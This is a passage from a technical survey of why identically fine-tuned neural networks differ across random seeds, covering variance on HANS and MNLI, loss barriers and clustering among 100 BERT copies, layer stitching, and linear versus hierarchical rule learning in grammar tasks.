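| Quantities, natural sentences | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Quantities, artificial sentences | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

Independent variation in single items accounts for less than 1% of the variance on HANS, but more than half on MNLI. The two sets about quantities test a similar skill, but only the one with artificial sentences has a large covariance. Zhou and colleagues mapped the correlations between HANS items and found blocks that matched the templates, which suggests that the covariance comes mainly from similarity between the sentences.

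This doesn't mean the differences on HANS are just a flaw in the test. By Jordan's result, the average covariance between items is the variance in quality on the distribution from which they came. If one copy scores 60% on a template and another scores 0%, each will score about the same again on another thousand sentences from it. The difference is real for that template, but testing more sentences from it can't show whether the difference extends to swapped subjects and objects in ordinary English.

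A better test would use many different templates and check whether copies that score well on one also score well on the others. In HANS, copies that did well on swapped subjects also tended to do well on relative clauses and prepositional phrases. This is only partial evidence, because it covers a handful of constructions with a small shared vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the variance and building diagnostic sets with more varied sentences.

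Ten runs are also too few to estimate these quantities precisely. On SNLI, another inference dataset, the part from separate items (0.13) was larger than the total (0.11). This implies a negative covariance, which would be hard to interpret as a difference in quality and is probably noise.

### How many runs are enough

More test items reduce the scatter within a run, but they can't reveal a kind of network that none of the runs produced. Suppose that 12% of runs generalize well and the rest rely on a heuristic. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) distinguishes these two kinds of network among the 100 BERT copies. The probability that *k* runs contain no member of the smaller group is

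(1 − 0.12)ᵏ.

The chance of missing the group entirely is 53% with 5 runs, 28% with 10 and 1% with 36. Many papers average over three to five seeds, which makes missing it more likely than not.

A single success is also easy to dismiss as an outlier. The chance of getting at least two members of the group is only 34% with 10 runs, but 94% with 36. Estimating the group's size takes even more runs. If 12 of 100 runs fall into it, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%.

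The number of runs needed depends on the question. Five may be enough to estimate an average when the scores form one tight cluster. But if 1% of networks behave badly, 100 runs have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

### Two groups behind one average

Papers usually summarize a population of runs as a mean with an error bar, which works badly if the runs fall into groups. Suppose that 88 runs score 10% on a diagnostic set and 12 score 90%. The mean is 19.6% and the standard deviation is 26 points, but no run scored close to the mean. A population with no groups, in which most runs score near zero and progressively fewer reach higher scores, could have the same mean and standard deviation. An error bar showing the standard error of the mean is even less informative, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows, whether or not the runs fall into groups.

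The simplest remedy is to plot every run's score. There is also a formal test of whether a distribution has a single peak, introduced by Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It starts from the curve F(x), the share of runs that score at or below *x*. If the scores have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two separate groups, it rises steeply, levels off in the gap, and rises steeply again. The dip is the distance between the observed curve and the closest single-peaked one:

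D = min over single-peaked U of [max over x of |F(x) − U(x)|].

To decide whether a dip is too large to be chance, the test compares it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. Among single-peaked distributions, the uniform is the hardest case because its random samples are the most likely to look two-peaked. The test needs no smoothing settings and no assumption about the shape of the groups, and *Z-Dip* (2025) credits the test's wide use to this simplicity.

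But the dip test can easily miss real groups. *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, Maechler's documentation of a widely used implementation, gives an example with two groups of 50 points whose centres lie three standard deviations apart, and the result is usually not significant. In a simulation in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, two equal groups had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart before the test reliably detected them, even with 31,000 points.

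Small groups of runs are even harder to detect. For two perfectly tight groups, the dip equals half the share of the smaller one, so an even split gives 0.25 but a 12% minority gives only 0.06. The dip needed for significance falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of runs, so detecting a small group takes many runs. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends using the dip test together with a second measure based on the shape of the distribution, since neither is perfectly reliable.

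A significant result on the dip test shows only that the scores have more than one peak. To learn whether the groups of runs follow different rules, an experimenter still has to compare their individual answers.

### Choosing the best run

When runs differ widely on a diagnostic set, an experimenter may want to keep the best one. The share of the variance that comes from real differences between runs, given in the earlier table, is roughly the fraction of a run's lead over the average that will remain on new items from the same source. A BERT-large run that scores five points above average on MRPC should keep about four of them, whereas a BERT-base run with a one-point lead should keep less than a tenth of a point.

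On HANS sentences that swap the subject and object, the best run should keep nearly all of its lead on new sentences from the same template. A fresh test set is still necessary, because choosing the best run favours whichever one happens to suit the template, and that may have little to do with grammar. Such an advantage can be narrow, as in the ImageNet results, where a run's success on sketches barely predicted its success on ObjectNet. A random split of HANS wouldn't solve this, because both parts would contain the same templates. The fresh set should use different sentence structures and vocabulary, and the experimenter should look at it only after choosing the run.

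Ordinary validation data can't replace a diagnostic set for choosing a network. Zhou and colleagues compared scores at many points during training and found that scores on the standard sets rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95, but correlated only weakly with scores on the diagnostic sets. They then chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on 80% of a diagnostic set and tested it on the remaining 20%. This raised the average score but didn't remove the variation between seeds. On HANS, the average rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, while the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On a set that targets word overlap, the average rose from 59.9% to 66.0%, and the standard deviation rose from 0.88 to 2.70 points.

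## Do networks with different strategies sit in separate regions of the loss surface?

HANS scores alone can't show whether the 100 copies of BERT follow different strategies or follow one strategy to different degrees. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the copies were in different minima of the loss surface, but they had only test scores as evidence. Later researchers measured the loss at points between the trained networks to see whether copies that behave differently on HANS also lie in separate regions.

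### Measuring the loss between two networks

A network with *d* weights is a point in weight space, which has *d* dimensions, one for each weight. The straight line between two trained networks θ_A and θ_B consists of the points

θ(α) = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

Moving along this line is called interpolation, and every point on it is a complete network. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two originals. The experimenter loads these weights, runs the network on a set of examples without further training, and records the loss.

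Averaging weights is different from averaging answers, and the point halfway between two good networks can be a very bad network. Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden units, and let relu(z) be *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is

f(x) = v₁·relu(w₁x) + v₂·relu(w₂x).

If w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1, the output is always *x*. If the two units swap places, so that w₁ = v₁ = −1 and w₂ = v₂ = 1, the output is still *x*. But halfway between these networks all four weights are 0, and so is the output. The loss therefore rises along the straight line between the two networks, although they compute the same function.

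Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss does not rise on the straight line between them. Where it does rise, Entezari and colleagues (2021) measure the barrier by comparing the loss at each point with a weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (α·L(θ_A) + (1 − α)·L(θ_B))].

The barrier height BH can miss a rise in the middle. Suppose that the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line are 0.60, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.60. Both ends have a loss of 0.60, and no point in between exceeds it, so the barrier height is 0. But the line crosses two dips with a hump between them. On the segment from the second point to the fourth, the ends have a loss of 0.45 and the middle has 0.55, which is a barrier of 0.10. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any such segment,

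CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of BH(θ(β), θ(γ)),

and here it is 0.10. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues introduced this measure in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. It suits fine-tuned language models because their loss on new examples often falls as one moves away from either end.

A basin is a region in which straight lines join the trained networks without a rise in loss. Juneja and colleagues allow a small tolerance ε. In their definition, the loss at any weighted average of points in the region is at most ε above the same weighted average of their losses:

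L(Σ αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + Σ αₖL(wₖ), where the αₖ are non-negative and add up to 1.

So no two networks in the basin have a convexity gap above ε. The reverse doesn't hold, because the loss can be flat along all three sides of a triangle connecting three networks and still rise in the middle.

### One basin for image classifiers

Before 2022, most of the evidence on linear connectivity came from image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of a network on the same pictures, with different example orders and random alterations. They then measured the classification error along the straight line between the copies' trained weights, and counted the pair as connected if the highest error was less than two percentage points above the average of the two ends. When the copies split at the very start of training,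 only a small network for handwritten digits met this criterion. For the larger networks, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had the same initial weights.

This changed when the copies shared the early part of their training. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, sharing the first 2,000 steps was enough, or 3% of its training on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed to share 20%. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could also have produced this result. Frankle and colleagues therefore trained copies of two networks for the full length after the split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those measured before.

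Pretraining gives runs a much longer shared start. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned networks on photographs, sketches, clip art and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two runs from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between two runs from random weights, even when those weights were identical. The weights of the fine-tuned runs stayed closer together, at a distance of 178 on clip art, compared with 822 for the runs from random weights. The fine-tuned runs also shared more of their mistakes, as the BERT copies do on MNLI.

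All 100 copies of BERT have the same pretrained weights. On this evidence one would expect them to lie in one basin.

### Barriers that disappear when neurons change places

The two-unit network above suggests one reason separately trained networks have barriers between them. The units in a layer have no natural order, and even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Two runs from different random weights could learn the same computation with the units in a different order. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains most barriers. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) restates the conjecture as the claim that one can reorder the units of most networks found by gradient descent so that no barrier remains between any two of them.

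Checking every ordering of the units is impossible for a large network, so researchers use approximate methods. One is to run both networks on the same inputs and pair up the units that respond most alike in each layer. With such methods, *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports zero barriers between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. It also constructs a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training did not produce them. It concludes that gradient descent favours solutions that can be aligned.

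Later work has qualified the conjecture. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates weaker from stronger versions of it and suggests that the strong version holds only when networks are wide enough. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) argues that width itself may matter more than the number of possible reorderings. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that when a whole transformer starts from new random weights, linear connectivity appears only on small datasets. It found none on ImageNet or three large text datasets, even after extensive searches over the order of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

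Reordering neurons is unlikely to explain the barriers between the BERT copies, since they all inherit their neuron order from the same pretrained model. Juneja and colleagues searched for a better ordering with the *Git Re-Basin* methods, and the best match they found left every neuron in place, though they note that the search could have missed a better one.

### Two clusters among the copies of BERT

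Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies with the highest accuracy on HANS's misleading lexical overlap pairs with the five that had the lowest. Lines connecting copies in the same group had little or no barrier in MNLI loss, while lines connecting copies from different groups tended to have large ones. This was the first sign that fine-tuning from one pretrained model can lead to more than one basin.

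They then computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 copies, measuring the loss at every tenth of the line between them on 512 random MNLI validation examples. The 4,950 pairs took 114 hours of GPU computing. They grouped the copies with spectral clustering, which treats each network as a node in a graph, with strong links between networks that have small convexity gaps. The method uses these links to place the networks in a low-dimensional space, where strongly linked networks are close together, and then divides them into groups. The clustering used no HANS data.

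They repeated the procedure on two other tasks. For QQP, a set of 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, BERT must decide whether two questions are duplicates. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs with the same words in a different order, which may change the meaning. For CoLA, BERT must judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, such as "Betsy buttered the toast" but not "Betsy buttered at the toast". The OOD sentences for CoLA come from linguistics papers that the training set does not use. They used 100 networks for QQP and 48 for CoLA.

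The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each cluster. The last column is the difference between the two means, divided by the standard deviation of the larger cluster.

| Test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | accuracy, % | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 | 2.5 |
| HANS, misleading lexical overlap | accuracy, % | 30.1 ± 11.0 | 9.6 ± 3.3 | 1.9 |
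| QQP (ID) | F1, % | 87.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 0.2 | 7.0 |
| PAWS-QQP | F1, % | 43.6 ± 0.5 | 42.4 ± 0.4 | 2.4 |
| CoLA (ID) | MCC | 0.601 ± 0.017 | 0.600 | 0.06 |
| CoLA (OOD) | MCC | 0.537 ± 0.015 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

F1 combines the share of reported duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the network finds. MCC is the correlation between the network's answers and the labels, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

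The 12 copies in the smaller MNLI cluster do worst on lexical overlap. Even the best of them scores only about 16%, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean of 30%. Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster "generalizing", but a typical member still wrongly answers "entailment" to more than two thirds of the misleading pairs.

The clusters also explain only part of the variation between seeds. A split into groups of 88 and 12 with means 20.5 points apart contributes a variance of

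0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5² ≈ 44,

while the variation inside the clusters contributes

0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3² ≈ 108.

The sum gives a standard deviation of about 12 points, which matches what McCoy and colleagues observed. Cluster membership therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the variance in lexical overlap scores. The rest is variation within clusters, almost all of it in the larger one, where no large barrier separates the copies.

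A copy's position between the clusters predicts its HANS accuracy better than cluster membership alone. Copies in the larger cluster that are close to the boundary behave a little more like the other group. The correlation between position and HANS accuracy was −0.65 (about 42% of the variance) when the loss was measured on only 256 examples, and stronger with 512. This looks more like a gradual difference, with few copies at one end, than two sharply distinct rules.

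The CoLA result depends on one of 48 runs, which accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps and had the best OOD score. One case in 48 is compatible with a true share of such runs anywhere from well under 1% to about 11%, and Juneja and colleagues accept that chance probably decided whether one appeared at all. They also chose the training script for CoLA because it produced more pronounced barriers than the one they had used for the other tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how common barriers are.

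### Flat minima and trapped runs

Another explanation for the barriers is that the badly generalizing copies sit in sharper minima, where the loss rises steeply in every direction. Many researchers have proposed that networks in wide, flat minima generalize better, though others dispute it. Juneja and colleagues tested this by searching for the largest rise in loss when each weight could move only slightly. This measure of sharpness predicted HANS accuracy poorly, and a regression on the clusters did much better.

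The badly generalizing runs might also just need more training. Juneja and colleagues checked this by comparing QQP networks at three stages of fine-tuning. They found that some runs near the boundary moved from the smaller cluster toward the larger one, but runs near the centre of either cluster moved closer to its centre. They conclude that the basins trap some runs. This counts against the idea that all the runs were heading to the same place when training stopped, at least for QQP. But the learning rate fell steadily after an initial warm-up, so the steps became smaller. A run in the smaller cluster might still escape if the learning rate stayed high.

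### Do the clusters mark strategies or quality?

The clusters differ in ID accuracy as well as on the diagnostic sets, so the smaller cluster may just contain slightly worse networks, which would explain their poor OOD scores. Juneja and colleagues reply that the best of the 12 copies is only 1 standard deviation below the larger cluster's mean on MNLI, compared with 1.3 on HANS. That difference is small, and the gap between the cluster means is larger on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.9).

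On QQP the objection is stronger. The ID scores separate the two clusters by seven standard deviations, and the best network in the smaller cluster is still five below the larger cluster's mean, compared with only 0.6 below on PAWS-QQP. The experimenters accept that the word-order heuristic behind PAWS-QQP may not correctly describe how the QQP clusters differ. The CoLA result supports their view, because the outlier's ID score is nearly the same as the average, but that is only one network.

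The difference in quality on MNLI also fits with the estimate in the previous section, where the copies' true accuracies appeared to vary by perhaps 0.15 points. Two groups of 88 and 12 with means half a point apart would by themselves produce a standard deviation of

√(0.88 × 0.12) × 0.5 ≈ 0.16 points.

So the clusters could account for nearly all of the real differences in ID quality. This is only a rough match, because the figures are rounded and the convexity gaps and ID accuracy come from the same validation set. Convexity gaps measured on the training data also predicted HANS accuracy, so the link to HANS doesn't depend on using the validation set twice.

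The constituent heuristic provides a better argument that neither cluster is simply better than the other. Copies that do well on misleading constituent pairs tend to fall in the *smaller* cluster, and across all copies, higher accuracy on these pairs goes with lower accuracy on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues infer that copies in the larger cluster recognize grammatical units and are misled by them, while copies in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

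The inference is plausible for the larger cluster, but the bag-of-words label fits the smaller one less well. A network that used only the word-overlap shortcut would score 0% on misleading constituent pairs. The copies in the smaller cluster do comparatively well on these pairs, so they must also be using something else. The differences are also modest, since all 100 copies scored between 3 and 24% on these pairs. The clusters have different tendencies, but the evidence doesn't show that each follows one simple rule.

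### Distance, curved paths and other ways of training

Plain distance between weights works almost as well as the convexity gap. Juneja and colleagues clustered the copies by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between weights, and found very clear clusters that predicted HANS accuracy well. The simpler barrier height BH gave a correlation of only −0.49. Computing distance requires no loss measurements, so it might matter most that the two groups lie far apart, with the barrier as a by-product.

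The experimenters consider an extreme version of this, in which all the networks sit around the rim of one round hill and the gap between two networks depends only on their distance apart. They reject it because a given increase in the gap goes with a larger increase in distance for pairs in the same cluster than for pairs in different clusters. This is evidence of some structure beyond distance, though they say the division between the two kinds of pair is not stark.

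The clusters are also less isolated than the word "basin" suggests. A straight line between them crosses a barrier, but a curved path can go around it. Experimenters find such a path by starting with a bent line between two networks and training the bend until the loss is low all along the line. Juneja and colleagues easily found paths of nearly constant ID loss between copies from the two groups. Along such a path, the loss on misleading lexical overlap pairs rose to a peak, so many networks have nearly the same ID loss but do worse on HANS than the badly generalizing copies. Training does not usually reach these networks, and the shape of the ID loss surface alone doesn't explain why.

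RoBERTa is the hardest case for the claim that loss barriers separate networks with different strategies. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI and found barriers about the same size as BERT's, but no clear clusters. Spectral clustering can still be set to divide these networks into two groups, so getting two groups is not by itself evidence of separate clusters. RoBERTa generalized much better than BERT to examples with misleading lexical overlap, and Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining removes the choice between basins. But Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa's HANS scores are also unstable across seeds, so large variation between runs doesn't require separate clusters.

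Changing the fine-tuning procedure had a similar effect. In one variant, the experimenter first trains only the new output layer, then all the weights. The loss surface for the output layer alone is a single bowl, so every run should reach about the same point before the other weights begin to change. This greatly reduced the convexity gaps between BERT copies, leaving only a slight outlier, which suggests that the output layer's random initial weights help determine which basin a run enters. However, the distribution of lexical overlap scores shifted only slightly. If the barriers had caused most of the variation, reducing them should have had a larger effect.

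Barriers matter in practice when people combine networks by averaging their weights, because the average of two networks from different clusters can land on the barrier between them and perform worse than either. Juneja and colleagues suggest that this may be why weight averaging works well for image classifiers but less well for text classifiers.

### Where the copies differ inside

A barrier gives no information about which part of the network differs. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues looked for the location in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, using the ten copies of BERT that score highest on misleading lexical overlap and the ten that score lowest. They joined the lower layers of one copy, *f*, to the upper layers of another, *g*:

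h(x) = g_{>l}(f_{≤l}(x)).

Here *l* is the last layer taken from *f* before switching to *g*. Joining two networks this way is called stitching. Some versions train a small connecting layer between the two parts, but Brown and colleagues passed the output of *f*'s lower layers to *g* unchanged. If the stitched network still does well on MNLI, the upper layers of *g* can use what the lower layers of *f* produce.

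They stitched all 190 pairs. When both copies came from the same group of ten, accuracy barely fell, whichever layer they were joined at. When the copies came from different groups, accuracy barely fell as long as the lower copy supplied no more than about three quarters of the layers, but beyond that accuracy on MNLI dropped sharply. A second method, which compares the statistical structure of the two networks' internal outputs on the same inputs, found the difference in the same late layers. BERT has twelve layers here, so the groups process sentences similarly up to about the ninth layer and differently in the last few.

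This is direct evidence about mechanisms, because it compares the networks' internal outputs. The experiment used only ordinary MNLI sentences, so it shows that copies that behave differently on HANS also differ internally on familiar inputs. But it covers only the 20 most extreme copies and leaves out the 80 in between, where a gradual difference would be easiest to see. It also doesn't identify what the last layers compute. The late layers of two copies could carry the same information in incompatible forms, and a trained connecting layer might then restore the accuracy.

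### Networks with known strategies

The differences between the BERT copies were unplanned, so experimenters had to infer them afterwards from HANS. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled the differences between networks. They trained some networks on pictures with a small coloured or plain box, placed according to the picture's category, and others on pictures without this cue. A network trained with the cue can learn to recognize the object or rely on the box. To test which it does, they remove the box, move it at random, or replace the picture and keep the box.

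Two networks are called mechanistically similar if the same set of changes to their inputs leaves the loss of both unaffected. This definition depends only on how a network's answers respond to changed inputs, so it compares the networks' rules more than their internal computations. Two networks that use different procedures to check whether parentheses are nested would count as mechanistically similar.

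Networks trained on pictures with the box behaved differently from those trained on pictures without it, and every straight line between the two kinds crossed a barrier, even after Lubana and colleagues reordered the neurons. Simple curved paths between them avoided the barrier, as with the BERT copies. The researchers then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on pictures without it. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier between the network before and after fine-tuning, and it still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network no longer used the box.

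They conjectured from these results that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if a barrier remains between them however their neurons are reordered. They do not claim the reverse, which fails for a linear model y = Wx because any two solutions can be averaged without a rise in loss, even if they rely on different parts of the input.

They also prove a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the average of relu(wⱼ·x) over its hidden units. If the loss is zero everywhere on the line between two such networks, the output for each training example is constant along that line. Each unit's contribution changes linearly along the line, except for an upward bend wherever the unit switches on or off. Upward bends can't cancel one another in a constant output, so no unit can switch. Every unit must therefore be active on the same training examples in both networks.

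The proof then compares networks that use features of different complexity. One feature might separate the categories with a single cut-off, while another needs several. A unit that helps with the complex feature is active on a different share of the examples than one that helps with the simple feature, so no reordering of units can match the two networks, and there is a barrier between them. This shows that a particular difference in strategy produces a barrier. The conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies a difference in strategy, and Lubana and colleagues support it mainly with experiments.

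One experiment goes beyond correlation by creating a barrier on purpose. The experimenters fine-tuned a network that relied on the box, using 2,500 clean pictures and two extra penalties. The barrier penalty pushed the loss along the line between the new and original weights up to a fixed height. The invariance penalty pushed the network to represent pictures of a category in the same way with and without the box. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for networks whose original training set had the box in 70% of its pictures.

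| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Picture replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Both penalties | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| Barrier penalty only | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| Invariance penalty only | 75.9 | 90 | 72.1 | 18.6 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box in 78.6% of the pictures where the box and the real content indicated different categories. With the barrier penalty alone, this fell to 8.3%, about what guessing among ten categories would give. Forcing a network across a barrier can therefore change its strategy, at least when the cue is this simple.

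The barrier penalty didn't determine which new strategy the network adopted. In another dataset, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to the main picture. A network trained on this dataset with only the barrier penalty scored 74.2% without the cue and 40.4% with it. It had learned to use the cue in reverse and was no more robust than before.

### What a barrier shows about rules and mechanisms

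The absence of a barrier is weak evidence that two networks follow the same rule. In the larger BERT cluster, networks without large barriers between them had HANS scores with a standard deviation of 11 points. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) emphasizes that the networks along a curved low-loss path are also different functions, which make different predictions on test examples. Loss on familiar data can stay constant while predictions on other data change.

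A barrier is somewhat better evidence of a difference in strategy, but only once the experimenter has ruled out a reordering of neurons. This is easy to check when the networks share pretrained weights but hard otherwise. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires the networks either to share the early part of training or to be aligned by reordering. A barrier between two large transformers trained from different random weights is therefore normal and doesn't show that they generalize differently. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* reports that linearly connected networks consistently generalized better. This links connectivity to how well networks generalize, but it doesn't show that barriers separate networks that learned different rules.

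A barrier is stronger evidence of different mechanisms, though still incomplete. If two networks performed the same computation with the same neurons, their weights would differ little in any way that matters, so we would not expect a barrier between them. A barrier that remains after reordering the neurons therefore suggests that the internal computations differ, and the stitching results support this for the BERT copies. But multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant also preserves a network's function. Lubana and colleagues expect ordinary training to keep such differences in scale small, whereas *Git Re-Basin* leaves open how much they matter.

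Networks can work by different mechanisms and still follow the same rule. For example, two networks that check nesting by different procedures would probably have a loss barrier between them and still agree on every string. Finding a barrier therefore can't replace testing the networks on inputs where the rules would give different answers.

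## Do runs split into distinct rules, and how does the training data shift the split?

Testing networks on inputs where two rules give different answers is easiest when the experimenter already knows the candidate rules. Experimenters can know them in advance in artificial tasks with ambiguous training sets, like the parentheses task.

### Early experiments with recurrent networks

In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, with different seeds. The task was to replace each symbol in a string with three symbols from a set assigned to that symbol. The training strings had 5 to 10 symbols, with no symbol repeated within a string. On new strings of this kind, all 50 runs scored between 99.73 and 99.88%. On strings of 11 to 15 symbols,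 they scored between 0.15 and 97.60%, with an average of 32%. Runs that did well on strings with repeated symbols tended to do badly on long strings (the correlation was −0.71).

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 recurrent networks to apply lookup tables. Each of eight tables assigned a three-digit output to every three-digit string of zeros and ones, and the networks also practised applying two tables in succession. For each pair of tables, the researchers held back two of the eight inputs, which a network would get right if it had learned to apply one table and then the other. About 2% of the runs scored above 80% on these inputs, and 0.75% scored above 90%, so a sample of 100 runs could easily have included none above 90%. Liška and colleagues report that the initial weights did not determine which runs succeeded, and credit minor factors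 such as the order of the tasks.

### Question formation and tense inflection

Both experiments show large differences between runs, but we can't identify the rules behind the failures from the scores. Those rules are easier to identify in two English grammar tasks.

In question formation, the network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so it depends on how the words group into clauses. In tense inflection, the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present, choosing between forms such as "swims" and "swim". The linear rule matches the verb to the nearest noun before it, and the hierarchical rule matches it to the subject.

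| Task | Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | the same |
| Question | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |
| Tense | My zebra by the yak swam. | My zebra by the yak swims. | the same |
| Tense | My zebra by the yaks swam. | My zebra by the yaks swim. | My zebra by the yaks swims. |

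The training questions and tense changes include only sentences on which the rules agree, and the OOD test includes only sentences on which they differ. Networks often make unrelated mistakes later in the sentence, so experimenters score only the first word of each question or the main verb of each tense change. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

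In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 1,200 recurrent networks on question formation, 100 for each combination of six architectures and two versions of simplified English. Only one architecture strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. In another, most runs followed the linear rule, but one run scored almost perfectly on the out-of-distribution test.

All six architectures also chose the main verb's auxiliary more often when the language's auxiliaries had to match their subjects in number. That version of the language used "do", "does" and their negatives, while the other used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which have the same form for singular and plural subjects. A sentence such as "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks" gives a hint about clause structure, because "do" matches the distant "walruses" and not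 the nearer "newt".

The same three researchers extended the experiment to tense inflection in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020). On question formation, runs of one architecture that differed only in their seed scored from 17% to 90%. On tense inflection, every architecture that read sentences word by word almost always followed the linear rule. Only a network whose structure matched the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. When the training data clearly favoured either rule, both the word-by-word and the tree-based networks learned that rule. The architectures' preferences on ambiguous data therefore reflected biases rather than limits on what they could learn.

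### Longer training

Petty and Frank reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that transformers, too, strongly prefer the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attributed such results partly to early stopping, the common practice of ending training once ID accuracy stops improving. When they stopped there, OOD accuracy averaged under 40% on question formation and under 50% on tense inflection. When they continued to 300,000 steps, the average rose to around 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect.

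Murty and colleagues called this delayed improvement structural grokking. Grokking is a network's sudden improvement on new examples long after it has mastered its training set. In structural grokking, the network already does well on new ID examples and later changes its answers on unfamiliar sentence types. The researchers trained ten runs at each network depth, and the share that ever passed 80% also depended on depth.

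The training objective matters too. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five tasks with five seeds each. Only language modelling, which trains the network to predict every word of both the input and the output sentence, led to high OOD accuracy on all five tasks. Even so, accuracy averaged only about 75% on question formation and on tense inflection, with some runs reaching 100% and others falling short despite long training.

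### Runs that settle and runs that swing

Five or ten runs are too few to show how the results that make up such an average are distributed. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 small transformers on each of many versions of the training data for the two tasks. The networks had four or six layers, started from random weights, and trained for 300,000 steps on an artificial English with a 72-word vocabulary. All of them reached 100% ID accuracy.

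On the original question data, every run had 0% OOD accuracy around the time the training loss levelled off, so every network followed the linear rule. The runs then diverged, and in many of them OOD accuracy rose and fell by large amounts. ID accuracy stayed perfect, so it did not reveal these changes.

Qin and colleagues measured the swings with total variation, the average change in OOD accuracy from one saved version of the network to the next:

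TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|.

They saved each network every 2,000 steps, which gives about 150 changes per run. A run that stays at 0% has a total variation of 0. If accuracy climbs from 0 to 100% without falling, the changes add up to 1, so the total variation is 1/150, or about 0.007, however long the climb takes. If accuracy instead jumps between 30 and 70% at every save, the total variation is 0.4. The measure therefore stays low when a network learns a new rule late, but rises quickly when accuracy keeps moving up and down.

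In question formation, runs with low total variation ended with an accuracy of either 0 or 100%, regardless of the mixture of sentence types they had trained on. Runs with higher total variation tended to end further from both extremes. A plot of total variation against final accuracy is therefore shaped like a horseshoe, and the plot for tense inflection looks similar. This pattern does not follow from the definition of total variation, since a run that stayed at 60% throughout would also have a total variation of 0.

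In this task, the runs agree early in training, when all of them follow the linear rule, and disagree later. Some were still swinging at the end, even though the learning rate had fallen steadily. The experiment doesn't show whether they would all reach the hierarchical rule with much longer training. A run still at 0% after 300,000 steps may have settled there or may not have switched yet.

### How the mix of sentences moves the odds

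A sentence is right-branching when a relative clause comes at the end, attached to the object, as in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." It is centre-embedded when the clause attaches to the subject and interrupts the main clause, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move."

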